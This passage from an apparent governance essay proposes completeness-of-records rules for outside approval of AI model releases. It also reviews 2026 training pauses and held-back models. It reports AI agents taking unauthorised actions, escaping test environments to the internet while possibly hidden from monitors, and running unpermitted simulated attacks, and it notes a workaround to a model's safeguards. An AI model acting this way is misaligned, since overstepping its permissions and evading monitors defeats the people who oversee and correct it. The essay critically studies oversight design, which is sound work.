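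Finally, the file needs a decision memo that names the person who approved the release and gives the reasons. Other industries already have a model for this memo in the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because a developer may release one model in several forms. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A memo that justified the restricted release would not justify releasing the model to the public without Fable 5's safeguards.

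Developers probably keep many of these records already. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on detecting and investigating critical safety incidents, reporting on models and assigning responsibility for risk. Much of the extra work would be numbering the records and giving someone outside the company a copy of the index.

### One release under two rules

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June. Its safety plan lists 40 tests, of which the model has passed 36 and failed four. The monitors were switched off for nine days during training. An engineer has written a note recommending a month's delay. The developer sends an outside body the results of the 36 tests the model passed and a memo in favour of release.

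In the first version, the body may only read and comment. A careful reviewer notices that only 36 of the 40 tests have results and asks about the other four. The developer replies that it is repeating them to rule out technical faults. The reviewer can't see the monitoring logs and doesn't know about the engineer's note. The body tells the developer's directors that it could not assess four tests, and the developer releases the model on 1 June as planned, having kept to every term of its agreement with the body. If the body's report takes 72 days to appear, as the summary of METR and Redwood's summer review did, the public reads about the missing tests on 12 August.

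In the second version, the developer may not release the model without the body's approval, and the body withholds approval if any record is missing. The developer must file a numbered list of tests before testing begins, and its monitoring log must have an entry for every day of training. On 1 June the body finds that records of four tests and nine days of monitoring are missing. It can hold up the release for that reason alone, without proving or even suspecting that the model is dangerous.

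The developer now has a reason to hand over the four failures, because waiting delays the new product. Under review rights alone, the only consequence of silence was a critical remark in August. Grossman's buyer could offer less for a closed box, and this rule similarly gives the body something to withhold. The numbered list would also defeat the crude concealment in the 200-file example.

The nine days are harder to deal with because no logs were recorded. The developer should be allowed to repair the gap, since otherwise one failed monitor could block a model's release forever. The developer could retrain from the last checkpoint before the gap with the monitors on, which would be thorough but expensive. A cheaper repair would be to test the checkpoints from before and after the gap for changes in behaviour. The rule should list the acceptable repairs in advance, so that the developer and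 the body don't have to negotiate them a week before a launch.

Once the file is complete, the developer may release the model even though it failed four tests, because the rule requires only complete records. The person who signs the memo can no longer claim ignorance of the failures, which could matter in a later lawsuit, but a determined executive could accept that risk. To prevent such a release, the body would need the power to refuse approval based on the evidence, and a standard for how many failures are too many.

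| Failure | With review rights only | When missing records mean no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Developer never submits the release | Remains | Remains, unless someone checks running models against approvals |
| Developer leaves out failed tests | Remains, though reviewers may notice | Prevented for tests listed beforehand |
| Someone falsifies a record | Remains | Remains without a second copy |
| Reviewers deadlock | They may issue no joint report | Less likely, since they need only agree on whether a record exists |
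| Company controls publication | Remains | Remains, but the release waits while the body argues |
| Evaluators lose a contact | Remains | Reduced, since the index tells them what to ask for |
| Nobody acts on a finding | Remains | Prevented for missing records, remains for bad results |
| The tests miss a dangerous fault | Remains | Remains |

The last row describes a serious limit on any system of records. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model cannot complete within the rules. Before that change, an oversight body could have checked every number on Anthropic's list, found nothing missing and approved one of these models.

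The same approach could work for training, with the developer filing its logs at regular checkpoints and continuing only if the set was complete. A weekly check would catch a monitor that had been off since Monday. But in September the agent reached the chatbot and OpenAI stopped the run within a few hours, so no outside committee could have met in time. For events that fast, the body has to rely on the developer's own alarm, though it can test the alarm beforehand and read the log afterwards.

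Someone also has to enforce the completeness rule. Members of the AI Evaluator Forum and other signatories hope the forum's open letter will lead to standard terms, and the letter points to one set, AEF-1, that some evaluators have begun to use. Such terms could include the rule, but a developer that broke it would face only a complaint or a suit for breach of contract. A developer's directors could enforce it from inside. At Anthropic, a separate trust has appointed a majority of the directors, though Yoshino and Lemos point out that the trust's governing agreement is secret and that shareholders can override it. A law or a court order would be much harder for a developer to set aside when a launch was at stake.

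### Who stopped training and releases in 2026

Several developers paused training or held back a model in 2026, so there is some evidence about who makes these decisions in practice.

| Decision | Who made it | What prompted it | Outsiders' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline, 12 June | US government | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | The government ordered it; Amazon researchers found the method |
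| GPT-5.6 goes only to selected partners at first, late June | OpenAI | Security concerns | The White House asked for it |
| Pause of some training environments and cyber tests, summer | Anthropic | Unauthorised actions by its agents | No outside order reported |
| Two-week pause of some training, announced 18 August | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible hacking ability | Hugging Face had told OpenAI of the attack |
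| Pause of training of the most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | An agent's escape to the internet | No outside order reported |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, reported 28 September | OpenAI | Internal tests | No outside order reported |

The companies themselves made all the decisions about training. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. In its announcement, OpenAI did not mention any outside order or any decision by its Safety and Security Committee. METR and Redwood were testing OpenAI's monitoring system during those weeks, so their work may have influenced the repairs, but OpenAI did not credit them with the pause.

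After three incidents that it disclosed in July, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, its own tests of those models for a short time, and its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that most of the training had resumed, but that some environments would stay paused until staff had reviewed them by hand.

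OpenAI also decided for itself when to end the September pause. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and they escaped from closed environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could exploit one with some effort. It announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks later. A day before the announcement, METR and Redwood had said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the separate flaws they found in the summer. An outside check before the restart would have been valuable, because OpenAI had much to gain from judging its own repairs sufficient.

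OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is the best evidence that a company can restrain itself. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Britain's AI Security Institute had found related problems in an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. With OpenAI's standard safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra carried out a simulated attack it had no permission for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute's findings may have made OpenAI more alert to the problem, but both Rai and Eastern Eye attribute the decision to internal tests. OpenAI did release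 GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards that the institute's tests had left out.

OpenAI deserves credit for these decisions, which it says caused great cost and delay to its research. They are less convincing as evidence that companies will stop whenever they should. The August pause came after agents had broken into another company's systems, and employees had warned about poor monitoring months earlier. The public also hears about models that a company holds back, but seldom about internal arguments that end in a release. Counting the pauses therefore does not show how often OpenAI or Anthropic failed to pause.

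The US government was the only outside body that forced a model off the market. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone three days after their release. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

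The government had the power that METR lacks, but it showed much less evidence. Anthropic says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials supplied only verbal evidence. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the one working exploit in the Amazon report. Anthropic is not neutral about an order that shut down its newest product, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. The controls lasted 18 days, during which Anthropic trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute to govern this through a transparent and fair process. A rule about records should therefore apply to both sides, with the developer filing its tests and the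 government giving reasons that the developer can answer.

GPT-5.6 is a less clear case. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small set of partners, and calls this the first such request before a launch. OpenAI publicly attributed the limited preview to the government's request (Combs, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, 2026). When the limits ended in July, a White House official denied having given OpenAI permission and said it had not needed any (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). But the request came less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to treat it as more than a suggestion.

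### Leaks, delay, capacity and publicity

An oversight body can check whether a record exists without holding its contents. Developers could otherwise object that a body with access to all these records would be a tempting target for thieves, and METR has already had an access key stolen. When staff create a file, software can compute a fingerprint, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone edits the file later. The body keeps the fingerprints and the developer keeps the files, so if the body later asks for test 17, it can tell whether it is getting the original. WADA had to recover deleted logs to date the changes in the Moscow database, but a set of fingerprints from 2015 would have exposed those changes at once. Fingerprints do not help if a file was false from the start, and even the name of a test might reveal something about a secret model.

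Outside testing brings another risk. Anthropic says its incidents took place in other organisations' testing environments, and it has asked those testers to make changes. An oversight body would add much less risk by checking an index and reading files on the developer's premises than by running dangerous tests itself, which would require good containment.

Delay is the objection with the most political support. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, argued in June that limits on access to the most advanced models would undercut the country's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A completeness rule could certainly cause pointless delays if it covered too much. Suppose that a release file has 400 records and that an honest company loses or misfiles each one with probability 0.5%. The chance that the file is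 complete at the first attempt is

0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 13%,

so the rule would hold up seven honest releases in eight. If it covered only the 20 most important records, about 90% would pass first time. The body could ask for the other 380 without making the release wait for them.

The delay depends on how long a repair takes. If an honest developer can repeat a lost test in two days, it will seldom lose more than a few days, less than either of OpenAI's pauses. The body could also start checking while the developer is still testing. Anthropic spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with outside organisations before the launch, so a check of the index could have been done in that time without delaying the launch. Fully judging whether a model is safe would take longer. Meta's Oversight Board took an average of 74 days to decide a case and see the decision carried out, even though its cases usually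 concerned a single post.

On the same figures, a small staff could probably check for gaps. A file of 400 records would have two gaps on average, which software could find in seconds. If a reviewer needed half a day to look into each gap, a release would take one day. Reading the records takes far longer. The Hugging Face investigators had transcripts that would each take 50 hours to read. A body with six people should probably check every index, read the 20 essential records in full, and sample the rest. It would still need experts to judge whether the tests were any good, and there are few outside the developers.

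Publicity has at times pressured companies into disclosing information, and some would argue that this pressure is enough without any of these measures. Facebook gave its Board the cross-check documents after a newspaper described them, and Microsoft admitted the Indian test after a former OpenAI employee talked to the press. Publicity is also cheap, and a government can't easily turn it against a company it dislikes, as it might with a power to block releases.

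The main weakness of publicity is that it often comes late. The Board had already ruled on Trump's account when the Journal revealed the scale of cross-check, and about two years passed between Microsoft's test and the first public report of it. Publicity also depends on someone who knows what happened and is willing to say so, and fewer people at OpenAI may be willing after the dismissals there.

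A developer that refused to let anyone delay its releases could still agree to publish one line on the day of each launch, stating how many of the listed tests have results on file and how many the model failed. In the example of 1 June, customers and journalists would have learned that day, rather than on 12 August, that the outside body had seen only 36 of the 40 results. The line would reveal no trade secrets, and it would give the body's staff, who could not have stopped the release, a figure to ask the company about in public.
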